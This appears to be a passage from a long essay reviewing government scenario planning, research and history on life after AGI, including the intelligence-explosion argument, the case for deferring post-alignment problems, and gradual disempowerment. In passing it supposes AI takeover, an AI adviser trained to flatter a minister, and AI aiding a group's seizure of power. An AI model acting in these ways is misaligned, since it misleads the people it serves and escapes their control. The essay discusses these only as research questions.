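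Job loss was among the factors it dropped, on the grounds that unemployment depends largely on how independently AI can work. Its scenarios can still mention jobs, but two scenarios can't differ in unemployment alone. The British officials instead treated displacement as a separate uncertainty. In two of their scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, yet one country keeps people involved and creates many new jobs, while the other has unemployment at recession levels. If both are plausible, knowing what AI can do isn't enough to predict what will happen to workers.

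The centre also left out a sudden take-off, which it defined as AI moving from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It reasoned that such a take-off would mostly raise the risk of misalignment. That may be true, but a change this fast would also leave towns no time to find new sources of tax revenue.

The centre left out some good futures for a different reason. It considered it plausible that powerful AI models would be freely available without large-scale misuse, but excluded this combination because misuse is more relevant to policymakers. That's understandable, since officials rarely need contingency plans for good outcomes. But if every team does this, officials will have detailed scenarios of attacks and arms races and few of a society they might want to build.

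### Plans that don't depend on a date

The UK scenarios don't include probabilities. Sarma and colleagues see forecasts mainly as a way to structure scenarios. They warn planners against settling on futures that seem comfortable and probable, because tools for a harder case often work in an easier one. They also think officials have neglected forecasts partly because forecasts rarely show how a decision would change the outcome. For example, a minister can't decide whether to pay for retraining just from knowing that there is a 20 percent chance of mass unemployment. She would learn more from two forecasts of unemployment in 2032, one with the retraining programme and one without it.

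Planners can justify some policies without knowing how likely each scenario is. People lose jobs to AI in all five British scenarios, even Slow Burn, so faster statistics on job losses would be useful whichever came true. A permanent income for millions of people who may never work again would be justified only in the more extreme scenarios. To decide whether to start building a system to pay it, a finance minister would need a rough value for *p* in the earlier rule (*p* × *L* > *C*). Without probabilities, she can use the scenarios to identify options but not to decide how much to spend on each.

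### Official planning bodies

U.S. law now requires the defence department to plan for AGI. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate bill *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025) to create a committee of that name. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that by December lawmakers had put a version into the annual defence bill, under the broader name Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to Lawfare, the committee's members are senior defence officials who must forecast AI development, assess what adversaries are doing, propose ways to reduce risks and plan for systems such as AGI.

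The law took effect on 18 December 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the defence secretary had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, the committee must meet every quarter, and its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. Until then, Congress may have little to judge its work by. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted scenario work with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* also focuses on national and global security, and recommends that governments act immediately.

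A defence committee can sensibly plan for a cyberattack like the one in the Robot Insurgency game, but it is a much less obvious place to decide how displaced workers should live or what a government should tax, two of the main worries in RAND's economic games. In Britain, the Future of Work Unit and a planned AI Economics Institute are closer to those questions, and the Government Office for Science says they are working on how automation affects productivity and growth. If they also estimated how many displaced workers find new jobs, and how quickly, officials could replace the "half" in their two bleakest scenarios with a tested figure.

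## Research on the world after AGI, and the argument that it can wait

If people can no longer earn a living by working, somebody has to propose another arrangement. British officials left that to ministers, but a few researchers have started on this and other questions about the world after AGI. One of the broadest treatments is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse at the research organisation Forethought. They reject the view, which they consider common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment. In that view, humanity either fails to align AI and loses control for good, or succeeds and lets AI solve its other problems.

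### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything invented and discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. Astronauts would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

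If everything sped up equally, history would be the same, because Kennedy would also think ten times faster. But people, elections and court cases don't speed up. So in a second version, technology changes at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If Nora's town council met once a month, it would have ten months' worth of change to deal with at each meeting.

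They think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not if AI companies keep scaling up, based on how fast the supply of AI research is growing. They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the amount of hardware for running models grows 2.5-fold. The number of AI "researchers" could therefore grow 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5), compared with about 4 percent for human researchers. Once AI did as much research as people do, almost all further growth in research would come from AI.

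MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI research is growing 600 times faster, because 2,400 percent is 600 times 4 percent. That exaggerates the gap, because growth compounds. Doubling rates are a fairer comparison, and by that measure AI research grows about 82 times as fast (ln 25 / ln 1.04), which is still an enormous difference.

To work out how much research a century of progress would take, they use a standard model from growth economics:

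Ȧ/A = α S^λ A^(−β).

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort, and the left-hand side is the rate of progress. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, and β at 2.4, because people find the easy ideas first. A footnote in the June 2025 copy of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the calculation:

1. To make progress ten times faster at once, research effort must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
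2. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40 percent a year, or about 29-fold over the decade.
3. In total, effort must grow about 620-fold (21.5 × 29).

They round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which gives 10,000. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years, which is far more than 10,000. One passage gives the ten-year figure as ten billion, which contradicts their own table, but the conclusion holds with the smaller number.

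The result depends heavily on λ. A July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, argues that progress could stall even with millions of automated researchers, because somebody has to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. In the model above, that would mean a lower λ. If λ were 0.25 (an invented figure), the first step alone would take 10,000 times the effort, as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious estimate for the whole decade.

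Two versions of the paper also give different timeframes for parity, the point at which AI does as much research as people. The June 2025 version calls parity fairly likely "within the coming years", while the version on Forethought's website says "within the coming decade or two". The website version also warns that models with high scores on science questions may not be close to replacing scientists.

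### Beyond AI takeover

A century of progress would bring a century of problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse say little about AI takeover, because others have covered it, and concentrate on problems that would remain even if every AI did what its owner wanted. They also sort these by whether people can leave them until superintelligence can help:

| Problem | One of their examples | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
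| Destructive technologies | Insect-sized killer drones, one for every person on Earth, that would fit in a single large hangar | No, it may arrive before superintelligence can help |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI that argues for any falsehood as well as the best lawyers and lobbyists | No, for the same reason |
| Concentration of power | A dictator whose army and civil service consist of loyal machines | No, it may arrive early, and the chance to prevent it may pass |
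| Permanent values | A regime that copies its beliefs into AI supporters who never waver | No, the chance to act may pass |
| Digital minds | Votes for AI systems, which would favour whichever copied themselves fastest | No, the chance to act may pass |
| Space | One country or company claiming most of the solar system's resources | No, the chance to act may pass |
| Technology that shapes preferences | Parents who alter their children's brains to protect a religious belief | Mostly yes |

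They include good outcomes too. A century of technical progress might more than double average incomes, and robots could raise them much further. However, they discuss the loss of wages mainly as a way for owners of capital and land to gain power. They don't describe what Nora would do after her firm stopped needing a bookkeeper, or what her children would study. On this reference's scale, they have a worked-out picture of the period's politics but not of household life.

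They also have the beginnings of a plan. They want governments to let civil servants use the best AI models, which security and procurement rules often prevent, and to spread data centres across democratic countries. They propose agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. (Sarma and colleagues at RAND suggested a similar trigger.) They suggest that machine learning researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. The researchers would need to do this soon, because they will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs.

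One of their ideas for slowing the explosion is for developers to improve algorithms faster now. That would leave less room for a sudden leap later, so the explosion would start earlier but spread over a longer period. This could give people more time with good AI advice before the hardest decisions. It could also leave them less time to solve alignment, and nobody can take back an algorithm that turns out to be more powerful than expected.

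### The deferral argument

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an opponent who thinks that nearly all of this can wait. The argument runs as follows:

1. Alignment comes first, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other plans irrelevant.
2. An aligned superintelligence would be better than people at answering the remaining questions.
3. Waiting for its help costs little.
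4. People should therefore work on alignment now and leave the rest until later.

The first premise, that other plans are useless if AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, is true, but it doesn't follow that alignment should get all the effort. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill puts the chance that humanity survives this century above 80 percent, and the value of the future if it does below 10 percent of what is achievable. If those limits were the exact figures, the expected value of the future would be 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent of what is achievable. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add 0.1 percentage points (0.01 × 0.1). Raising the quality of the future by one point would add 0.8 (0.8 × 0.01), eight times as much.

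He also thinks the quality of the future is probably harder to improve. If raising quality by a point took eight times as much work as raising the chance of survival by a point, the advantage of working on quality would disappear. Also, nobody knows how to measure "10 percent as good." A reader who put the chance of survival at 20 percent and quality at 50 percent would reach the opposite conclusion.

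Some of the questions that can supposedly wait are part of alignment. Developers have to decide what an AI should do if the president gives it an order that may violate the constitution, and how sure it must be before it refuses. If they wait until superintelligence exists to decide, they will already have built one that responds to such an order in some particular way.

The second premise is the most plausible. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept it for drug discovery, where AI may repeat in an afternoon a laboratory's ten years of screening compounds by hand. But an answer is useful only if someone asks for it and acts on it. A minister might be barred from using the system, distrust it, or have an AI adviser trained to flatter him. How much superintelligence helps therefore depends partly on early decisions about who has access to it and what character its developers give it.

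*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* makes the stronger objection that an aligned superintelligence must either have fixed values or let the people in charge change its goals. If its values are fixed, its developers have already settled the questions they meant to leave open. If its goals can be changed, the answers depend on whoever controls it.

A third possibility may be to give AI systems neither fixed values nor a master. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should entrust most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect on moral questions. He would first require that such a system be aligned, coherent and well tested. Testing it would be difficult because testers can examine its current beliefs, but they also need to know where fifty years of reflection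 will lead it and whether they would regard the result as wisdom or as a malfunction.

The third premise concerns waiting, which does obvious harm when people are dying of preventable causes. In a discussion called *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them* (EA stands for effective altruism), one participant agrees that malaria charities would be worth supporting even if AGI were certain to end disease soon. Since nobody is certain of that, the participant asks whether the money would do more good in alignment research.

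Waiting has other drawbacks that are easier to overlook. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence may not speed that up much. The people who hold office when it arrives will have won their posts earlier. A group could also use AI of only moderate ability to seize a country, and would then own the superintelligence that might have advised everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a seizure could come before an AI takeover, because an AI can take power more easily if powerful people help it.

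### What can be said for waiting

The best case for deferring this research begins with how little today's researchers can contribute. Ten people studying the rights of digital minds for five years would do fifty person-years of work. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an initial population of 100,000 AI researchers at expert human level, who could do the same amount of work in less than four and a half hours and would know what digital minds were like.

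Early work can also do harm. People in 1925 could not have written good rules for the internet, and bad ones might still be in force. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that many of the century's challenges were impossible to foresee. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* argues for pausing AI but concedes that an aligned superintelligence might deal with these problems better than humans, who mostly don't care about issues like the welfare of wild animals. It also considers a compromise in which developers build human-level AI, use it to help with the world's major problems, and go no further until people are ready. Researchers would then get much of the help they are waiting for before anyone has a superintelligence.

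In this framing, it is reasonable to defer questions that stay open while people wait. The question of property in space is a good test because it seems as remote as any on the list.

About one two-billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth, so industry in space could eventually grow far larger than all industry on the ground. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first profitable asteroid mine opens in 2033 and superintelligence arrives in 2035. If everyone has left the question of who owns space resources for superintelligence to answer, the first company to reach an asteroid keeps what it finds. The superintelligence then recommends that all countries share the proceeds. It may be right, but by then the company's home country has the only space industry and little reason to agree. Land gives the same kind of lasting advantage. Russia expanded its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s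 and 1900, and it is still powerful today largely because of that territory.

The two leading countries would find it easier to agree to share resources before they knew which of them would win. Suppose each has an even chance of getting everything, and each values a share of the resources by its square root, so that the first half is worth more than the second. A guaranteed half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, while the gamble is worth 0.5, so both should agree to share. Once one of them has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is still worth only 0.71, so it prefers to keep everything.

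The winner might also break the treaty, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard. Someone who favors waiting could add that the last major space treaty has lasted nearly sixty years, so a bad new one might last as long. But negotiators don't have to settle the shares now. They could agree on temporary rules, or on rules that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new space agreements by around 2027, so there may soon be a chance to include such terms.

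Delaying the settlement of other star systems would lose almost nothing. Probes travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light would need up to 30 billion years to reach most of the galaxies within range, so a ten-year delay would add about one part in three billion to the journey. But launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at that speed would take less energy than the sun emits in a minute, and whoever settles a star system first may be able to defend it indefinitely. Waiting for better advice is therefore safe only if nobody launches in the meantime, so governments would first have to agree on a ban.

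### Losing influence without a takeover

The argument for waiting also assumes that people will still be in charge when the time comes to ask for help. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill all these roles, those institutions can keep running without people.

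Each step could be sensible on its own. A hospital gives its appointments to an AI because it makes fewer mistakes, a ministry lets one draft regulations because it is faster, and companies hand over management because of the competitive pressure that Dean Ball described. Twenty years later, a strike would stop nothing and a tax revolt would cost the government very little. People could still vote, but officials would have fewer reasons to care about the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this danger and add that competition might force the process to continue whether or not it made people better off.

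A serious objection is that gradual disempowerment mostly results from poor alignment, so solving alignment would prevent it. If AI systems are aligned, each person could have one to represent them. It would invest their savings, read every proposed law, bargain on their behalf and warn them if their position was weakening. People who own part of the economy would then keep roughly the same share as it grew, even if they did no work.

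The reply is that a good representative can't always stop a race that harms everyone in it. A country's AI might correctly predict that replacing human officials would weaken the country's citizens, yet recommend it because a rival country has already done so. Aligned AI might make agreements to stop such races much easier to reach. The main dispute is whether it would make them easy enough.

The objection also holds only for people who already own some capital. If Nora owns a millionth of one percent of the economy and keeps that share while output grows 200-fold, she becomes 200 times richer. Her neighbour rents his home and has no savings, so his AI representative would have nothing to invest without a tax or a gift of capital. Somebody still has to decide on one of these while the neighbour has enough influence to ask for it.

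### The post-AGI workshops

Four of the paper's six authors, David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, organised a workshop on the subject, held on 14 July 2025 alongside the machine learning conference ICML. Their announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, asked what roles humans could play in a world transformed by AGI, and which good outcomes, "if any", would be stable. An equilibrium here is an arrangement that lasts because nobody who could upset it would gain by doing so.

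The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in his keynote whether goodness can compete with agents that care only about copying themselves and using up resources. According to an attendee's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), he said that safe AI may be slower to develop or more expensive to run, and that good values are a handicap if they rule out things a rival is willing to do.

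Two of the speakers disagreed over whether states would keep looking after people they no longer needed. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argued from history that technological competition sometimes pushes states to treat their own citizens worse. Liam Patell of the research group GovAI replied with a model in which citizens' welfare can survive if only two states are competing. The result is encouraging but fragile, since there may not be just two competitors.

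Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed that the relationship between parents and children could be a model for a world of very unequal minds. Good parents show that it is possible to have power over someone and still care for them. But children grow up, and parents expect to give up their authority, whereas people might fall further behind superintelligence every year.

One reason the workshop produced few detailed pictures of the world after AGI may be that most of the talks were short. The thirteen talks in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's list of videos last a little over two hours in total, and all but the two keynotes are between five and thirteen minutes long. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust had five minutes to discuss where wealth might end up. Duvenaud concluded that nobody had yet proposed an "especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI".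 He hoped the workshop would make people realise that there was still basically no plan, but feared that it would instead make experts look as though they had the problem under control.

Rosenberg's charge needs to change in light of Duvenaud's conclusion. These researchers had considered the world after AGI but had not found a version of it that they expected to go well.

The organisers then announced a second meeting, for 3 December 2025 in San Diego, in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*. The draft programme included the economist Anton Korinek and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic. A third meeting was scheduled for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. Its announcement, again called *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, lists a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future", a subject Duvenaud had found missing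 the year before, and one by David Krueger on how a pause in AGI development would work.

Different organisers scheduled P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* for 26 April 2026, at the ICLR conference in Rio de Janeiro. The workshop asked scientists to assume that AGI was widely available and to work out which of their research would still matter. Rosenberg would probably have liked this question, because it invites researchers to consider how AGI would affect their own jobs before anyone else's.

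### Wages and purpose

Economists have modeled some of the consequences. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh treat work as a set of tasks ranging from simple to complex, with machines gradually taking over the harder ones. In their model, wages depend on whether automation outpaces investment. Automation lowers pay by pushing workers into the tasks that remain, while investment in machines raises it by making those tasks more valuable.

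If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If the complexity of what people can do has a limit, and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation runs ahead of investment and too many people compete for the remaining tasks. So Nora couldn't infer much about the next ten years from one year of rising pay for bookkeepers, because in this model wages can rise for a long time and then collapse.

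Korinek and Suh model what the market would pay people, and Jacobs and Imas at Google DeepMind have compared policies for dealing with the results. Most proposals for replacing wages, including OpenAI's fund and Plan A's dividend, begin with one country. Paying even $1,000 a year to each of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would cost $8.2 trillion, or about 7 percent of today's world output, and $1,000 is far too little to live on in most rich countries. Rapid growth could make the payments affordable, but the countries where the growth happened would have to agree to share the gains.

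In *Deep Utopia* (2024), published a year before Rosenberg's essay, Bostrom supposes that people have solved the practical and political problems and asks what would give their lives purpose. In what he calls shallow redundancy, nobody needs to work for money, but people still have reasons to exercise, bring up children or learn the piano. In deep redundancy, technology removes those reasons too. A pill could make you as fit as a daily run would, a machine could bring up your children better than you can, and you could acquire a pianist's skill without practising.

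Hassabis's answer at Davos, that people already find meaning in sport and art, deals only with shallow redundancy. Bostrom's own answer is that people could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as football players do when they agree not to touch the ball with their hands. He adds that some purposes depend on other people. If your grandmother wants you to visit her, a perfect copy of you isn't a substitute, because she wants to see you.

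This last layer may also answer Teslo's worry about how people would remain useful to one another, but it is limited by how many people want something from you in particular. Someone with a large family and a choir they have sung in for years might have plenty of such purposes, while a widower who moved to a new town for work might have hardly any once the work was gone. Bostrom gives a much fuller account of purpose than anyone at Davos did, but he assumes that income and power are already settled. Combining his book with the economists' models would still leave unexplained how people get from falling wages to a world in which money no longer matters.

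### The size of the effort

There seems to be no reliable count of the people or money devoted to these questions, so nobody can say with confidence how the effort compares with technical safety research. The organisers' speaker lists give a rough minimum. They contain 34 different names, from thirteen speakers in July 2025, twelve whom the Schwartz Reisman Institute listed for December and ten announced for May 2026, with one person appearing twice. Some of the names were tentative, and many of these people mainly do other work. The lists also leave out most economists, philosophers and policy researchers in the field.

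Counts of post-AGI researchers are also uncertain because the boundary between their field and technical safety is unclear. At the July workshop, Jacob Steinhardt, who heads the nonprofit research lab Transluce, suggested publishing many examples of AI systems acting on good values, so that future models would learn from them. Someone counting researchers could classify his time as either technical safety or post-AGI research. Depending on such choices, one honest count could be several times larger than another count of the same people.

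Forethought considers the quality of the future more neglected than survival, and *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* claims that AI companies barely work on problems beyond alignment, apart from a weak effort at Anthropic on subjects such as AI welfare. Both are arguing for more attention to these problems, and Google DeepMind's economists are a partial counterexample to the second claim. A funder could gather better evidence by asking grant recipients how many hours they spend on making AI safe and how many on studying how people would live with it, then publishing the totals.

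## Why the question has been neglected

Complaints that AI researchers ignore what would follow success are older than Rosenberg's essay. Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Superintelligence* that the pioneers of AI expected human-level machines soon but mostly did not consider that the machines would go on to surpass people. He added that they mostly didn't think seriously about safety or ethics either, which astonished him even by the standards of the period. But some of the best-known people in early computing did write about machines cleverer than themselves, and a few also described how people would live with them.

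### Turing, Wiener and Good

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control. He thought intellectuals would fear for their jobs, but probably without reason, because they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. This brief picture of life afterwards is hard to believe, because if the machines soon surpass everyone, there is no obvious reason to pay intellectuals to try to keep up.

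*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) is mainly about control. Wiener warned that a machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only when they can no longer stop it. In his example, a man programs his bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, an early statement of the alignment problem. He ended by urging people to imagine as fully as they can where their new powers might lead, but he didn't do this himself in the article. He had considered the effects on workers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where he predicted that automatic factories would cause worse unemployment than the Depression, but he was writing about much simpler machines.

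In 1959, the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking wartime codes, wrote that once machines took over science and technology, people would no longer need to work, and that the result could be utopia or extermination (reprinted in Muehlhauser 2012).

Three years later, Good (1962) described some of the consequences in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The end of disease would cause overpopulation and cheap robots would cause unemployment, so the machines would have to give political and economic advice, partly to make up for problems caused by their own existence. He joked that the advice would work if it was sensible and came in an impressive box. He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two to meet at a summit, perhaps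 by satellite, and connect themselves together. His guess for the date was 1978.

On the four-level scale, Good had a picture, at least of politics. He didn't say how the unemployed would get an income, but the AI researcher Oliver Selfridge did in the next entry in the same book. In three sentences, Selfridge proposed that being unemployed is harder than most jobs and should pay accordingly, and that if it paid enough, people would willingly give up half the money to have a job. He was probably half joking, but his idea separates two losses. People without work lose a wage, which a government can replace with a basic income, and they also lose something to do, which they might pay to get back.

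Good's most famous paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), has less about life after superintelligence. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It describes the intelligence explosion and calls the machine the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, points out that Good mentioned that the human race might become redundant but wrote mainly about theories that might help to build the machine.

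### A villa on Lake Como

Powell writes mainly about a June 1972 meeting that most histories of AI leave out. Nine men from AI research and the computer industry, along with the director of a bank, spent several days at a villa on Lake Como discussing the social implications of machine intelligence. The organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, included Good's 1966 paper in the readings.

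Michie gave his guests the same questionnaire on the first and last days. He asked when machines would approach adult human intelligence and whether there was a significant risk of a takeover. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would atrophy, improve or stay the same, which is very close to the question Rosenberg asked fifty-three years later.

His guests worried that people would lose their freedom as machines made more decisions, that political megalomaniacs would use the machines, and that countries would compete ruthlessly to build them. They hoped for better tools for artists and a richer mental life for ordinary citizens. They couldn't decide whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with machines into "mixed societies". Yet their joint conclusion proposed no action and said that the technology needed more time to develop.

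Michie also put his questions to 67 British and American computer scientists, and Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published results. Müller and Bostrom reproduce the answers about dates:

| Years until machines reach adult human intelligence | Answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 17 |
| 50 | 19 |
| More than 50 | 25 |

Müller and Bostrom label these figures as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, and AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* gives 63 respondents, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, 37 of the 62, or 60 percent, expected human-level machines within about fifty years, by the early 2020s. About half of those who answered the question about a takeover called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

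Powell writes that this was the same survey Michie had used at the villa, but Müller and Bostrom mention no answers about cultural life. Someone who knows the poll only from their account would think Michie had asked about dates, industrial uses, brain research and a takeover, but not about how people would live.

### A textbook and a panel

In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made a version of Rosenberg's complaint in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the field's standard textbook. In a short section near the end, they asked what would happen if AI succeeded. They compared AI researchers to the literary theorists in David Lodge's novel *Small World*, who have no answer when somebody asks what would follow if they were right. Russell and Norvig were asking students to think about what would happen after the machines arrived, but they didn't try to describe the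 society that would result.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had a better opportunity to consider the question in 2008, when its president, Eric Horvitz, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel met at Asilomar in California the following February. Most members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about losing control of AI on a large scale. They suggested that the field explain to the public why its scientists were not more worried. They also discussed nearer problems that would affect daily life, such as machines that seem to care about their users but feel nothing. The panel didn't consider life after superintelligence, which most of its members didn't expect.

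Bostrom is therefore right about most of the field. But decades before anyone could build the machines, Good, Selfridge and Michie had considered what would happen once the machines arrived. Their colleagues knew their work, so ignorance alone can't explain why so few people took up the question.

### Unpredictability

The question may have been neglected partly because nobody can know what comes after superintelligence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and argued that people's existing models of the world would then stop working. He compared the event to a wall across the future that science fiction writers could not see past. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains that a superintelligence would be hard to foresee because, by definition, it notices possibilities that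 people don't. If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, discovering it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. The same is true of good outcomes, since nobody would need a superintelligence to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease if a writer could set out exactly how it works.

People can often predict a result without predicting how it will come about. A beginner can't guess a chess champion's moves, since otherwise he could play as well as she does, but he can be almost certain that she will win. Similarly, a bookkeeper can't know how a superintelligence would do her work, but she can predict that it would do it for less than her wage, and ask what she would live on.

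Unpredictability doesn't explain the neglect, because most people are vague about life with human-level AI as well as life with superintelligence, as Hassabis was at Davos. Vinge himself looked beyond his wall later in the same essay. He wondered what would become of the self if minds could merge and copy themselves, and whether a person who lived for thousands of years without growing would end up like a tape on a loop.

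The mathematician John von Neumann made a more modest version of the argument in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes. He thought most first guesses about how technology would transform the world were wrong, and that it would be unreasonable to demand a complete recipe in advance. In his view, people could specify only the qualities they would need: patience, flexibility and intelligence. This is a good argument against relying on one detailed plan, but also a reason to compare several futures, as the British government did with its five scenarios.

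Suppose a town considers five futures, each with a 10 percent chance of happening, and can spend $50,000 on a measure that would save the town $300,000 in any future where it helps (all figures are invented). If the measure helps in only one of the futures, its expected benefit is $30,000 (0.1 × $300,000) and the town should not buy it. If it helps in three, the expected benefit is $90,000 and the town should buy it. The town can do this calculation without knowing which future is coming, but somebody has to describe the futures first.

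### Distance

People may also fail to picture life after superintelligence because it seems far away. In a 2002 study, the psychologists Nira Liberman, Michael Sagristano and Yaacov Trope asked people to imagine events such as a camping trip happening either soon or months later, and to sort 38 related objects into groups. People who imagined a distant event used fewer, broader groups. The researchers took this as evidence that people think about distant events more abstractly.

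A larger experiment by Ana Sánchez, Chelsea Coleman and Alison Ledgerwood in 2021 found a similar effect with a different test. People who had thought about a day one year away were more likely than people who had thought about the next day to describe locking a door as "securing the house" instead of "putting a key in the lock". The effect was small, at 0.276 standard deviations. If the answers follow a normal distribution, a random person from the one-year group would give more abstract answers than a random person from the one-day group about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if distance made no difference. The effect might be larger for events thirty years away, but the experiment didn't test that.

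The economist Robin Hanson applied this research to the future of technology. He distinguishes between "near" thinking, which is practical and detailed, and "far" thinking, which uses broad categories and ideals. He suspects that far thinking is partly for show. A person who holds noble opinions about the year 2100 makes a good impression and faces no consequences if they prove impractical. She uses near thinking to plan for next month's rent, because a mistake would cost her money.

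The hopes that Rosenberg's contacts mentioned sound like far thinking, and distance could also explain why more people predict job losses for the country than for themselves. But if distance were the main cause, people who expect superintelligence within a few years should picture life after it much more concretely than people who expect it in 2060. Teslo's acquaintances in San Francisco thought superintelligence was close enough to be frightening but still had little to say about ordinary life, so distance in time can't be what stopped them.

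Hanson's own work shows that people can break the habit of far thinking. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes in detail how a society of copied human brains would earn its living, build its cities and choose its friends, though readers may find that society repellent or impossible.

### Dull utopias

George Orwell noticed in 1943 that writers are much better at describing hell than heaven. In his essay *Can Socialists Be Happy?* he argued that people can imagine happiness mainly as relief from something. The Cratchits' Christmas dinner in Dickens is convincing because they are poor and Christmas comes only once a year. He compared most inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

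The writer and philanthropist Holden Karnofsky made a related argument in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021). Descriptions of a perfect society tend to sound dull because nothing goes wrong, homogeneous because the writer has chosen one way of life for everyone, and alien because the society lacks things that readers love about their present lives. A reader may like the idea of a world without money worries but recoil when a writer tells her that she will spend her mornings in a communal garden.

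If this explanation is right, people will describe good futures by listing the problems that have gone, and will be vague about what replaces them. Much of what AI companies publish fits this pattern. In his hopeful essay, for example, Amodei promises an end to several diseases.

But Amodei found that essay easier to write than the one about risks. And the questions that most people neglect, such as how a town would replace its property tax, don't require an attractive answer. A future in which half the office workers in a country lose their jobs is easy to describe, and novelists have been writing about unhappy societies for centuries. The difficulty of describing a utopia might explain why people say little about purpose and pleasure after superintelligence, but it can't explain why they also say little about practical matters such as pensions.

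### Careers and funding

Researchers get jobs, grants and reputations mainly for results that other people can check. A new training method that raises a test score from 70 to 80 percent is publishable. An essay about family life after AGI may be wise, but no experiment can confirm it for years, and colleagues may think less of its author. If these incentives explain the neglect, we would expect researchers to think about life after superintelligence but leave it out of their professional work, and to be most cautious when funding is short.

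The Lake Como meeting is the best-documented case. In April 1971 Michie planned to call it "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher", and he described it to his funders entirely in terms of threats, such as unemployment and damage to people's view of their own intelligence. By June 1972 he was calling it a meeting on "social implications", and his guests listed about as many benefits as risks. Meanwhile, the mathematician James Lighthill had been reviewing AI research for the British government. When Michie set the final agenda, he knew that Lighthill's report would severely criticise his work and recommend moving money away from building robots.

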